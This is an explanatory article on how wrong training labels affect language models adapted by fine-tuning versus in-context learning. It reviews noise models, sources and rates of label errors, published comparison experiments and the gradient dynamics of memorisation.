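# How label noise affects fine-tuning and in-context learning

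## Label noise and the ways a language model learns from labels

Label noise means wrong labels in the data from which a model learns. A label is the answer someone attached to an example, such as "positive" for a film review or "spam" for an email. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and developers can use labelled examples to fit it to a task. They can train its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. They can also leave the weights unchanged and either put a few examples in the prompt or use the examples to choose the prompt's wording. Researchers have often reported that wrong labels reduce the accuracy of trained classifiers more than that of prompted ones.

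We can compare these ways of learning on one small task. A company has 1,000 film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and wants a language model to classify new ones. 200 of the labels are wrong, and nobody knows which. The noise rate, written ε, is the share of wrong labels, here 0.2. The company measures the result on separate test reviews, which we assume are all labelled correctly.

### Five routes for the same thousand labels

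Full fine-tuning uses all 1,000 labels, usually several times each. For each review, the model computes a probability for "positive" and for "negative", and the loss is large when the recorded label gets a low probability. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, describe a training step that averages the loss over a small batch of examples, computes its gradient, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The formula has no term for whether a label is right, so on the 200 mislabelled reviews each step makes the wrong answer more probable. The change stays in the weights, where it can affect the classification of any later review.

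LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. Developers freeze the original weights and train small matrices beside them. A typical weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, LoRA trains two thin matrices with 65,536 numbers in total and adds their product to the frozen matrix. LoRA uses the same 1,000 labels and the same loss as full fine-tuning, so a wrong label enters training at the same point, but it can change far fewer numbers.

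In-context learning changes no weights. In the version that *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2024) formalises, a retrieval program picks the labelled examples, called demonstrations, that are most relevant to each new input and places them before it in the prompt. The model then computes how probable each candidate label is as a continuation, and the most probable one becomes the answer. Kang and colleagues used ten demonstrations, so only ten of the company's 1,000 labels would affect any one answer. If retrieval is as likely to pick a mislabelled example as a correctly labelled one, two of the ten are wrong on average. About one prompt in nine contains no wrong label, and about one in thirty contains five or more. Replacing the demonstrations removes the influence of the old ones entirely. If developers write one fixed prompt for all reviews, any wrong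 labels in it affect every answer.

Prompt optimisation uses labels to score candidate instructions. A program generates the candidates, runs the model with each one on the labelled reviews (all 1,000, or a sample to save computing time), counts how often the answers match the recorded labels, and keeps the highest-scoring candidate. The labels change only the wording of the prompt. A wrong label distorts the score because a candidate that classifies the mislabelled review correctly loses a point. Some optimisers also show a language model the reviews where a prompt's answers differed from the labels and ask it for a better instruction, so a mislabelled review can influence the wording directly.

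Soft prompt tuning uses gradient descent to train part of a prompt. A prompt reaches the network as a list of vectors, one for each word or word fragment. Developers can add, say, 20 vectors at the front that correspond to no words and train only those. If each vector contains 4,096 numbers, training adjusts 81,920 numbers. All 1,000 labels are used, and wrong ones affect training through the loss, as in fine-tuning, but the model's weights stay fixed. The method therefore helps test whether damage comes from learning by gradient descent or from changing the weights.

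### The transition matrix

The noise rate measures how many labels are wrong, but not which classes are mistaken for which. Researchers describe this pattern with a transition matrix T, in which T(i,j) is the probability that an example of true class i is labeled as class j. Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label. A matrix with two classes shows little of this pattern, so the reviews in the next example have a third class, neutral.

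Under symmetric noise every example has the same chance ε of a wrong label, and with K classes each of the K − 1 wrong ones is equally likely, at ε/(K − 1). For ε = 0.2 and three classes:

| True class | Recorded negative | Recorded neutral | Recorded positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Neutral | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Positive | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Under class-dependent noise the chance of an error depends on the true class. Suppose annotators often take neutral reviews for positive ones and never confuse the two extremes:

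| True class | Recorded negative | Recorded neutral | Recorded positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Neutral | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Positive | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The noise rate is the sum, over classes, of each class's share of the data times 1 − T(i,i). If the three classes are equally common, the second matrix gives (0.10 + 0.40 + 0.10)/3 = 0.20, the same as the first. (Terminology note: the literature also calls symmetric noise "uniform", and class-dependent noise "asymmetric" or "class-conditional".)

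Both kinds are popular in experiments because they are easy to make. A researcher flips labels in a clean dataset with the probabilities in the matrix, and so knows ε exactly. Zhu (2025), in *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing*, identifies this control as the main advantage. The drawback, according to Zhu, is that both kinds assume the text doesn't affect the chance of an error once the true class is fixed, and real labelling often violates this assumption.

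To see what the assumption hides, go back to two classes and suppose that one review in five, in each class, is ironic. Three quite different processes can then produce the same 200 errors:

| Process | Chance of error, plain reviews (80%) | Chance of error, ironic reviews (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ironic reviews are harder | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
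| Annotators take irony literally | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

All three rows of the table have the same transition matrix, with 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.2 off it, because a single matrix averages over texts. A full description needs a separate matrix for every text x, with entries T(i,j | x). The second row is instance-dependent noise, where the content of a review affects the probability of a wrong label, but the correct label is still the most probable one for every kind of review. The third row is systematic error, where the wrong label is the most probable one for a recognisable kind of review. The rule "take irony literally" then fits the recorded labels perfectly, and a model can learn it like any other rule.

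Zhu describes a real case from news classification, in which Hedderich and colleagues automatically labelled an article "World news" if it contained a term from a list of countries, capitals, major cities and global organisations. A report on a sports match in Madrid would therefore always be labelled "World news".

T(i,j | x) is also hard to recover from noisy data. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) points out that the data do not determine it without further constraints. In a set of reviews, for example, each text normally occurs once, with one label, so a "negative" on a puzzling review could equally be a correct label for a negative review or a wrong label for a positive one.

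Human labeling errors depend on content, at least for images. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers to relabel, three times each, the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They sorted the images of each true class into five clusters by visual similarity and estimated a separate row of T for each cluster. If errors depended on class alone, a class's five rows would differ only by chance. They differed by more than that, and a test against synthetic class-dependent noise with the same average matrix gave p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶. The test shows that the dependence exists but doesn't measure its size, and the result may not hold for text.

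### Where wrong labels come from

Some label errors are slips caused by fatigue or inattention, which Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, list among the causes of error even in expert annotation. A tired annotator who clicks the wrong button produces nearly symmetric noise. Hard cases produce instance-dependent noise instead. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, suggest that this can happen because people tend to judge an example by its parts, and a part can point to the wrong class. For example, an annotator might label a film review positive because three paragraphs praise the camera work, even though one line dismisses the film.

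Unclear guidelines do more damage, because every annotator who follows them errs in the same direction. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that error rates above 20% usually indicate a problem with the guideline rather than careless annotators. In their example, annotators labelled Twitter users' sentiment towards a topic from single tweets, although the label was meant to capture the user's attitude. After reading other posts by the same users, Xiao and colleagues judged 28 of 120 labels (23.3%) wrong. The sample is small, three of the authors did the relabelling, and some of the labels count as wrong only because the team changed the definition of the correct answer.

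Annotators can also share a misconception that didn't come from the guidelines, and a majority vote then preserves it. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, compared experts' part-of-speech tags for tweets with the majority vote of crowd workers, and the two disagreed on 20.46% of the words. The CIFAR-10 labels allow a rough check of how often errors coincide. Single workers were wrong about 18% of the time. If three such workers erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, a majority vote with random tie-breaking would leave about 6% of the labels wrong. Wei and colleagues found 9.03%, so voting removed many errors, but fewer than it would have if the errors were independent.

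More and more labels come from other models. In *LlamBERT* (2024), for instance, the large model Llama-2-70b-chat labelled film reviews, and a smaller model then trained on them. Nahum and colleagues note that crowd workers increasingly rely on language models for help, so labels sold as human may also come from models. A model that misreads one ironic review will probably misread the next one too, so its mistakes may well be systematic.

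### Errors and legitimate disagreement

Two careful people can label the same review differently without either being wrong. *EVADE* (2025) uses the established term "human label variation" for different but plausible labels on one example. For tasks such as recognising emotions, *Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating a label as reasonable if someone who would have chosen another one can still accept the reasoning behind it.

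Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, turned a similar idea into a procedure. Their task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and gave a one-sentence reason for every label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own reason. At least one label failed on 188 items, or 37.6%, but the items came from a collection chosen for earlier disagreement, so this figure does not estimate ordinary error rates. Removing the errors lowered the average number of different labels per item from about 1.8 to 1.5, so most of the disagreement was not error by this standard. If a dataset records only one label per item, an experimenter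 who counts all the others as noise will overstate ε.

### Measured error rates

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, directly measured label errors in ten widely used datasets, including IMDB's 25,000 test film reviews. An algorithm flagged 1,310 of the IMDB reviews as possibly mislabeled, and five crowd workers checked each one. In 725 cases, 2.9% of the test set, fewer than three of the five supported the recorded label. The average across all ten datasets was at least 3.3%. But a majority agreed on the opposite label in only 173 of the 725 IMDB cases, and the other 552 look more like unclear reviews than errors.

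Chong and colleagues suspected that the checkers had been careless, so they repeated the exercise on the same 1,310 reviews with stricter controls. The number of doubtful labels fell from 725 to 541, while the number of clear errors rose slightly to 183, or 0.7% of the test set. One of the reviews they show ends "Definitely would recommend" but is labeled negative. IMDB's labels come from the reviewers' own scores, so a wrong label here means a score at odds with the text, rather than an annotator's misreading. Both counts are lower bounds, since nobody checked the reviews that the algorithm had not flagged.

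Label error rates are higher where the judgement is harder. Nahum and colleagues sampled 160 examples from each of four datasets, most of which concern whether a text is consistent with its source. Where a group of language models disagreed with the recorded label, two experts decided the correct one. They found that 6.2% of the labels were wrong in a paraphrase dataset and 21.2% in a dataset built from dialogues. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42.5% of 275 items from a logic benchmark, although annotators had to translate sentences into formal logic as well as choose a label. The company's 20% is therefore far too high for IMDB but realistic for a single hurried annotator or a difficult task.

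### The claim

Suppose the company uses its labels to fine-tune one classifier and to prompt another, then tests both on correctly labelled reviews. The claim is that the fine-tuned classifier's accuracy drops more than the prompted one's as ε rises. Each classifier's drop in accuracy is its sensitivity to label noise, and the difference between the two drops is the asymmetry.

The claim has three parts that need separate evidence. The first is whether the asymmetry exists when both classifiers are compared fairly on the same label errors. The second is why it exists, because the two routes differ at once in how many labels affect an answer, whether gradient descent acts on those labels, and how much the answer still depends on the pretrained prior (what the model would have answered before it saw any labels). The third is how far the asymmetry extends. Most experiments flip labels at random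 in classification tasks, but human labelling also produces systematic errors, and much of the data that shapes current language models consists of people's choices between two responses or example responses to imitate.

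## How sensitivity is measured and what direct comparisons found

When two classifiers start from different scores, "loses more accuracy" can mean several things. Suppose a company fine-tunes one classifier and prompts another on a hard two-class task, first with correct labels and then with a fifth of them wrong:

| Classifier | Clean labels | ε = 0.2 | Points lost | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
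| Fine-tuned | 90 | 80 | 10 | 11% |
| Prompted | 60 | 52 | 8 | 13% |

The fine-tuned classifier loses more points, but the prompted one loses a larger share of its clean score, and the fine-tuned one still scores 28 points higher. A company choosing a method needs the scores at its own noise rate, while someone studying how wrong labels affect a model needs to compare the losses and account for chance accuracy. Random guessing scores 50 on two equally common classes, so the prompted classifier started only 10 points above chance and lost 8 of them.

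A method that makes little use of labels will look robust to label noise, so a small drop in score isn't always a strength. In zero-shot prompting, for example, the model gets an instruction but no labeled demonstrations, so its score is the same at every noise rate.

### A line through the scores

A common way to put one number on sensitivity is to fit a straight line to the scores:

performance = β₀ + β₁ × noise rate

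Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning*, adopted this measure from earlier work by Yoo and colleagues. The intercept β₀ estimates the score with clean labels. The slope β₁ is the sensitivity and is usually negative. If scores range from 0 to 1, a slope of −0.2 means that every extra 10 percentage points of noise lowers the score by 0.02.

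The slope depends on which noise rates the experimenter tries. Wang and colleagues used 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. For these five rates, with s as the score at each, the least-squares formula reduces to

β₁ = 0.8 × (s₁₀₀ − s₀) + 0.4 × (s₇₅ − s₂₅)

The score at 50% noise does not affect the slope, and the score at 100% noise has as much weight as the score with clean labels. The slope therefore depends largely on performance when more than half the labels are wrong, although few people would train on such data.

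Real curves of accuracy against label noise also bend. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports the accuracy of three models after fine-tuning on Yelp reviews with some of the positive and negative labels flipped. The experiment did not test in-context learning.

| Model | Clean | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
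| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

GPT-2 lost 0.6 points over the first 20 percentage points of noise and 13.3 points between 30% and 40%. As slopes, these are −0.03 and −1.33. Someone who tested GPT-2 only up to 20% would call fine-tuning robust, and someone who tested it at 40% would not. (Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of its labels flipped than with none, so individual figures in the table could easily be off by a few points.)

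### Same models, same examples

Wang and colleagues describe their experiment as the first systematic comparison of fine-tuning and in-context learning under label perturbations. They used three models, GPT2-Large, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with 774 million to several billion parameters. The six datasets covered film-review sentences (MR and SST-2), whether one statement follows from another (RTE, with two classes, and CB, with three), news topics (AGNews, four classes) and question types (TREC, six classes).

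Wang and colleagues started each run from 16 labelled examples and used them with the same model in two ways, as the training set for fine-tuning and as the demonstrations in the prompt. They added symmetric noise to the labels, searched for good fine-tuning settings on each dataset, and repeated every run with five random seeds. They scored the results by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The F1 score for a class combines precision (the share of the model's assignments to that class that are correct) with recall (the share of the class's true members that the model finds).

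Averaged over the six datasets, the scores were:

| Model and route | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | β₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large, fine-tuned | 47.1 | 39.5 | 35.9 | 32.2 | 28.9 | −0.174 |
| GPT2-Large, in context | 37.9 | 36.4 | 32.0 | 29.8 | 29.4 | −0.094 |
| GPT2-XL, fine-tuned | 45.6 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 33.0 | 28.0 | −0.165 |
| GPT2-XL, in context | 40.0 | 40.6 | 36.2 | 33.5 | 33.5 | −0.080 |
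| GPT-J, fine-tuned | 44.8 | 41.2 | 36.8 | 30.5 | 25.4 | −0.198 |
| GPT-J, in context | 47.3 | 42.0 | 36.3 | 30.9 | 29.4 | −0.187 |

The slope is steeper for fine-tuning than for in-context learning with all three models, and about twice as steep with the two GPT-2 models. Fine-tuning also loses a larger share of its clean score with each model. Dividing each slope by its intercept gives the predicted loss from clean labels to 100% noise, which is 37% to 43% of the clean score for fine-tuning. For in-context learning, it is 25% with GPT2-Large, 20% with GPT2-XL and 40% with GPT-J. It is less clear which method scores higher at a given noise rate. At 25% and 50% noise, fine-tuning leads by 3 to 4 points with GPT2-Large, and the two methods are within 1.5 points of each other with the larger models.

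Wang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is less sensitive to wrong labels than fine-tuning. Their results support this well for the GPT-2 models, but for GPT-J the slopes differ by only 0.011, or about one point as noise rises from 0% to 100%.

### How much of the result survives

At 25% noise the GPT-J result points the other way. Fine-tuned GPT-J loses 3.6 points (44.8 to 41.2), while GPT-J in context loses 5.3 (47.3 to 42.0). Fitting the line only to the scores at 0, 25 and 50% gives these slopes:

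| Model | Fine-tuned | In context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | −0.224 | −0.118 |
| GPT2-XL | −0.200 | −0.076 |
| GPT-J | −0.160 | −0.220 |

So the published ordering for GPT-J depends on the scores at 75% and 100% noise. Neither ordering is reliable, because the four GPT-J averages at 0% and 25% noise have standard deviations of 9 to 13 points. Some of that spread probably comes from differences between datasets.

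A slope fitted from 0 to 100% noise also mixes the ability to learn from partly wrong labels with resistance to reversed ones, which other experimenters have tested separately. In a two-class task, labels with 50% symmetric noise carry no information about the true class. Above 50%, more labels are wrong than right, and at 100% every label is reversed. With K classes, the labels carry no information at ε = (K − 1)/K, which is 67% for CB, 75% for AGNews and 83% for TREC. Past this point, a learner that follows its labels faithfully will score below chance and below a learner that ignores them.

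A more basic problem is that many of the scores with clean labels are close to guessing. On the two-class tasks, which make up half of the datasets, the fine-tuned models averaged between 47.2 and 51.6 with clean labels, and the prompted ones between 46.3 and 54.0. Random guessing scores about 50 when the two classes are equally common. Neither method had learned these tasks well on average, so wrong labels had little room to lower the scores.

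This floor effect can make either method look less sensitive to noise. On two-class tasks, fine-tuned GPT-J lost 1.7 points between 0% and 50% noise, while GPT-J in context lost 10.5. But the fine-tuned model started at 47.2 and had almost no room to fall. On the three datasets with more classes, the effect favoured in-context learning. GPT2-Large in context scored only 21.9 with clean labels, where guessing would average roughly 25 if the classes were equally common, and it lost 2.4 points by 50% noise. The fine-tuned version started at 42.6 and lost 17.6.

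The fairest part of the data is the multi-class results for GPT2-XL and GPT-J, because both routes start clearly above guessing:

| Multi-class tasks | Clean score | Points lost at 25% noise | Points lost at 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, fine-tuned | 41.9 | 8.7 | 17.4 |
| GPT2-XL, in context | 33.7 | −0.4 (a gain) | 4.7 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned | 42.4 | 3.9 | 14.3 |
| GPT-J, in context | 40.6 | 4.6 | 11.4 |

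The asymmetry still appears here for GPT2-XL. For GPT-J, it appears only at 50% noise, where it is 2.9 points. The comparison uses three datasets, one of which (CB) has 56 test examples.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to wrong labels in the prompt, because replacing all correct demonstrations with wrong ones lowered GPT2-Large's score by 8.5 points and GPT-J's by 17.9. If sensitivity kept rising with size, in-context learning could lose its advantage over fine-tuning, but they wrote that they saw no evidence that larger models would reverse that advantage. GPT2-XL's score fell by only 6.5 points, less than GPT2-Large's, and GPT-J differs from the GPT-2 models in training data as well as size. Three models are too few to show a trend in either direction.

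Wang and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the models' attention scores, which measure how strongly a model draws on each earlier word. They used film-review prompts with five demonstrations and calculated the ratio between the scores of correct and wrong labels. As they added wrong labels, this ratio varied more in GPT-J (standard deviation 0.051) than in GPT2-Large (0.014), which they take as a sign that larger models can tell correct labels from wrong ones. This is weak evidence, because they used one dataset and, as they warn, attention scores aren't comparable between models.

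### Model size

Wang and colleagues at least held the model constant, which many comparisons of fine-tuning and prompting do not. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) showed how much this can matter. It examined the belief that prompted models perform better than fine-tuned ones on test data unlike their examples. Most earlier studies of this had prompted a large model, such as GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), and fine-tuned a much smaller one, such as RoBERTa-large (350 million).

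Mosbach and colleagues compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on OPT models of seven sizes, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they gave each method 16 examples and repeated each run with ten different samples of examples. The two methods scored about the same on ordinary test data. The researchers then tested models adapted to RTE on sentence pairs designed so that shared words suggest the wrong answer. Fine-tuning beat in-context learning by 12 points at 6.7 billion parameters and by 11 at 13 billion, but trailed it by 2 at 30 billion. If they had compared in-context learning at 30 billion parameters with fine-tuning at 350 million, in-context learning would have been 9 points ahead, and they might have attributed that gap to the method rather than to model size.

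They used the datasets' ordinary labels, with no noise added, but the same lesson applies to comparisons of noise sensitivity. If label noise hurts a large prompted model less than a small fine-tuned one, the cause could be the use of prompting instead of fine-tuning, or it could be the model itself, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone.

### The number of labels

A prompt holds a limited number of examples, and 32 from RTE were already too many for OPT. Fine-tuning can use thousands, so which method is better depends on how many labels a company has, even when all of them are correct. In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) looked for the number of labels at which a small fine-tuned model overtakes a larger prompted one. The fine-tuned models were base-size BERT and RoBERTa, and the prompted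 ones included Llama-3 8B, Mistral-7B and a small version of GPT-4o.

In the version of January 2026, Pecher and colleagues put the average break-even point at about 100 labels, but the datasets differ enormously. They also calculated a stricter point, at which the fine-tuned model's mean score minus one standard deviation exceeds the prompted model's mean plus one standard deviation. The table gives both for four of their eight datasets, with the stricter figure in brackets:

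| Dataset | Labels needed to overtake zero-shot prompting | Labels needed to overtake in-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment, 2 classes) | 350 (900) | 9,000 (20,000) |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions, 2 classes) | 4,250 (6,000) | 5,000 (not reached) |
| AG News (topics, 4 classes) | 40 (60) | 300 (800) |
| TREC (question types, 6 classes) | 30 (50) | 250 (600) |

Allowing for variance raised the required number by 100% to 200% on average. These figures compare small models with large ones, so, like the older studies, they don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning versus prompting. Some of the prompted models may also have seen the datasets during pretraining, which would make prompting look better than it is.

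Pecher and colleagues added no label noise, but we can roughly estimate how it would move the break-even point. If two classes are coded as +1 and −1, symmetric noise multiplies the expected average of the labels by 1 − 2ε. When the signal in each label is weak, estimating that average with the same relative precision then takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. At ε = 0.2 that factor is 2.8, so 1,000 noisy labels give about the same precision as 360 clean ones. For film reviews like those in SST-2, the fine-tuned classifier would then perform about as well as zero-shot prompting, which needs no labels, and much worse than in-context learning with clean demonstrations. This estimate is only an order-of-magnitude guide, because a neural network does much more than average its labels.

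Companies usually fine-tune on far more than the 16 labels used in experiments like those of Wang and colleagues. At 25% noise, four of the 16 labels are wrong, and the model has only 12 correct ones to offset them. The result is therefore weak evidence about fine-tuning on thousands of labels.

### Biomedical entity recognition

A more recent experiment used larger training sets and stronger prompted models. Ye and Mitchell (2026), in *Where do LLMs currently stand on biomedical NER*, studied named entity recognition, in which a model marks the terms in a text and assigns each a type, such as "disease" or "chemical". Their noise experiments used MedMentions-ST21PV, a collection of 4,392 biomedical abstracts with 21 entity types.

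One study fine-tuned BioLinkBERT, a model pretrained on biomedical text, on the training portion of 2,635 abstracts. It also prompted two general models, GPT-4o and Mistral-Small-3.1 (24 billion parameters), with ten annotated abstracts chosen for their similarity to the target abstract.

The wrong labels came from four other models, Phi-4, GPT-4o, Gemma-3 and Mistral-Small-3.1, which each annotated the training abstracts. Ye and Mitchell then removed wrong annotations at random to lower the noise in steps of 10 percentage points. They measure noise as one minus the F1 score of a model's annotations against the experts'. This counts missed terms and false alarms as well as wrong types, so 50 per cent noise is not quite the same as ε = 0.5.

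The F1 scores at 10% and 50% noise were:

| Source of the wrong annotations | BioLinkBERT, fine-tuned | Mistral-Small-3.1, in context | GPT-4o, in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.591 → 0.455 | 0.491 → 0.433 | 0.450 → 0.417 |
| GPT-4o | 0.595 → 0.494 | 0.481 → 0.471 | 0.456 → 0.437 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.594 → 0.463 | 0.483 → 0.483 | 0.455 → 0.455 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 0.598 → 0.521 | 0.497 → 0.487 | 0.475 → 0.485 |

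BioLinkBERT lost between 7.7 and 13.6 points. The largest loss for a prompted model was 5.8 points, and in several cases the score barely changed. Ye and Mitchell also used regression to test the difference between the slopes. The fine-tuned slope was steeper by 0.15 to 0.32 in units of β₁, depending on the prompted model and the source of noise, and all p-values were below 0.006. For comparison, the largest difference in Wang and colleagues' published slopes was 0.085.

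The fine-tuned model nevertheless stayed ahead until noise was high. With experts' annotations it scored 0.632, against 0.509 for Mistral-Small-3.1 and 0.457 for GPT-4o. At 50% noise it still led in seven of eight comparisons. At 60%, a level reached only with the annotations of Phi-4 and Gemma-3, the prompted models overtook it in three of four comparisons. A laboratory with 2,635 annotated abstracts would usually do better fine-tuning BioLinkBERT unless more than half of the annotation was noise.

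The experiment can't show that the difference in sensitivity came from using fine-tuning rather than in-context learning, because the two methods were tested on different types of model. BioLinkBERT, which was fine-tuned, is a specialised model that classifies each word fragment, while GPT-4o and Mistral-Small-3.1, which were prompted, are general models that write out the annotated text. The number of labelled abstracts also differs, from ten per prompt to as many as 2,635 in training. Ye and Mitchell fine-tuned Mistral-Small-3.1 on the experts' annotations, where it scored 0.583. Fine-tuning it on the noisy annotations as well would have separated the effect of the learning method from that of the model, but they don't report doing this.

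Even without noise, the number of labels can affect which model scores higher. When Ye and Mitchell cut the clean training set to 20 abstracts, BioLinkBERT scored 0.356 and Mistral-Small-3.1, with ten demonstrations selected from the same 20, scored 0.433. With 100 abstracts, BioLinkBERT scored 0.490 and Mistral-Small-3.1 scored 0.454.

The prompted results are also less precise than they look in the table. To save money, Ye and Mitchell tested the prompted models on only 40 abstracts, once for each setting. GPT-4o scored 0.485 with half-wrong demonstrations from Mistral-Small-3.1, higher than its average of 0.457 with correct demonstrations on the full test set. This difference is more likely due to the choice of 40 abstracts than to any benefit from noise. The p-values don't account for this uncertainty, since every noise level used the same small sample. Ye and Mitchell also caution that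 the finding comes from a single scenario.

A model can also be sensitive to label errors when its F1 score is stable. The errors in Gemma-3's annotations were mostly missing terms. As the noise in these annotations rose from 10% to 50%, Mistral-Small-3.1's recall fell from 0.497 to 0.449 and its precision rose from 0.470 to 0.523, so its F1 stayed at 0.483. The model had learned from its demonstrations to mark fewer terms.

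### Newer models

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues attribute the mixed results of earlier comparisons between the two methods to inconsistent experimental setups. They propose testing on artificial formal languages, because an experimenter can define exactly which strings belong to the language and be sure that the model has not seen the task before.

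In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gained similar control with a small geometric task. They placed pairs of whole numbers below 100 on a grid, drew a straight line through it, and labelled the points on one side "Baz" and those on the other "Rud". Llama3-8B learned from up to 200 examples per class, either in its prompt or by fine-tuning. Both methods used the same examples in the same order. The researchers repeated key experiments with newer models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma3 at 12 and 27 billion parameters.

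With Llama3-8B, fine-tuning and in-context learning reached similar accuracy at a similar pace but made different mistakes. In context, the model tended towards the rule "which number is larger?", presumably learned in pretraining. When the examples in the prompt strictly alternated between the classes, the model continued the pattern and gave every new point the same label. Experimenters who add noise to a prompt should therefore try several orders, because they could otherwise mistake an effect of order for an effect of the wrong labels.

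Confavreux and colleagues report these comparisons with correct labels. Swapping some of the Bazs and Ruds in the same design would directly test the asymmetry on current models, with hundreds of labels instead of 16. Searches up to October 2026 found no published experiment that fine-tuned and prompted the same 2025 or 2026 model on the same mislabelled examples. For now, the same-model evidence consists mainly of Wang and colleagues' results for GPT2-Large, GPT2-XL and GPT-J.

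## Why fine-tuning takes up wrong labels

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights most on examples where the model gives the recorded label a low probability. Once the model has learned the task, most of these examples are mislabelled, so wrong labels cause most of the further change in the weights.

### The gradient of a wrong label

A classifier computes a score z_k for each class k and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

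p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, L = −log p_y, where y is the recorded label. Substituting the softmax formula gives L = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j), and the derivative with respect to each score is

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − t_k

where t_k is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. The gradient at the output is therefore the predicted probability minus the label. For the recorded class its size is 1 − p_y, which we can call the label's pull.

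Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on each of the company's 1,000 film reviews, 200 of which are mislabelled. Each correct label then has a pull of 0.01, so the 800 correct labels together have a pull of 8. On a mislabelled review, the recorded class has a probability of 0.01, so the label has a pull of 0.99. The 200 wrong labels together have a pull of 198, which is about 96% of the total.

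The balance is different earlier in training:

| Probability of the true class | Pull of 800 correct labels | Pull of 200 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.80 | 160 | 160 |
| 0.90 | 80 | 180 |
| 0.99 | 8 | 198 |

At the start, when the model is guessing, the correct labels pull four times as hard as the wrong ones, so the model learns the task. If it had to give the true class the same probability on every review, training would stop when that probability reached 0.80, where the two pulls cancel. The model would still classify every review correctly.

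Wrong labels start to do harm when the model can treat individual reviews differently. A rare phrase or an actor's name may appear in only one review, and if that review is mislabelled, no correct label opposes the pull on it. The average loss at the balance point is 0.50, and memorising all 1,000 labels would bring it close to zero, so gradient descent can still lower the loss a great deal. As the probabilities of the correct labels approach 1, their pull shrinks toward zero and the wrong labels drive the rest of training.

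These figures describe only the output scores. The effect on the weights also depends on how each weight influences each score, and pulls from different reviews can cancel, so the ratio of 198 to 8 doesn't predict how much accuracy falls. It does show that late in training, most of the pull on the scores comes from mislabeled reviews. In-context learning has no such stage, because the model doesn't compute a loss on its demonstrations or revisit them to correct its answers.

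### Fitting, settling and memorisation

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, studied this process in BERT, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters. They randomly changed up to half of the training labels in CoNLL03, a collection of news texts, and fine-tuned BERT on it to recognise named entities. Over many passes through the training data (epochs), BERT's performance went through three phases.

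During fitting, performance rises quickly on both the training and validation data, as BERT learns patterns that many examples share. During settling, performance on both stays flat for several epochs. BERT keeps giving the correct answer for mislabelled words in this phase, so it does worse than random guessing when scored against their wrong labels. During memorisation, performance climbs again on the training data but falls on the validation data. The settling phase was shorter when more labels were wrong.

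With 30% of the labels wrong, validation performance during the settling phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. The mislabelled words were also easy to find at this stage. Tänzer and colleagues trained BERT for four epochs, split the training examples into low-loss and high-loss groups, and treated the high-loss group as mislabelled. This detector's F1 score was 94% at 10% noise and 98% at 50%.

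Pretraining seems to make the settling phase possible. A BERT with random initial weights had no such phase and began to fit the wrong labels while it was still learning the task. The pretrained language models RoBERTa and DeBERTa went through the same three phases as pretrained BERT. But an image model pretrained on ImageNet started memorising at once, so pretraining alone doesn't guarantee a settling phase.

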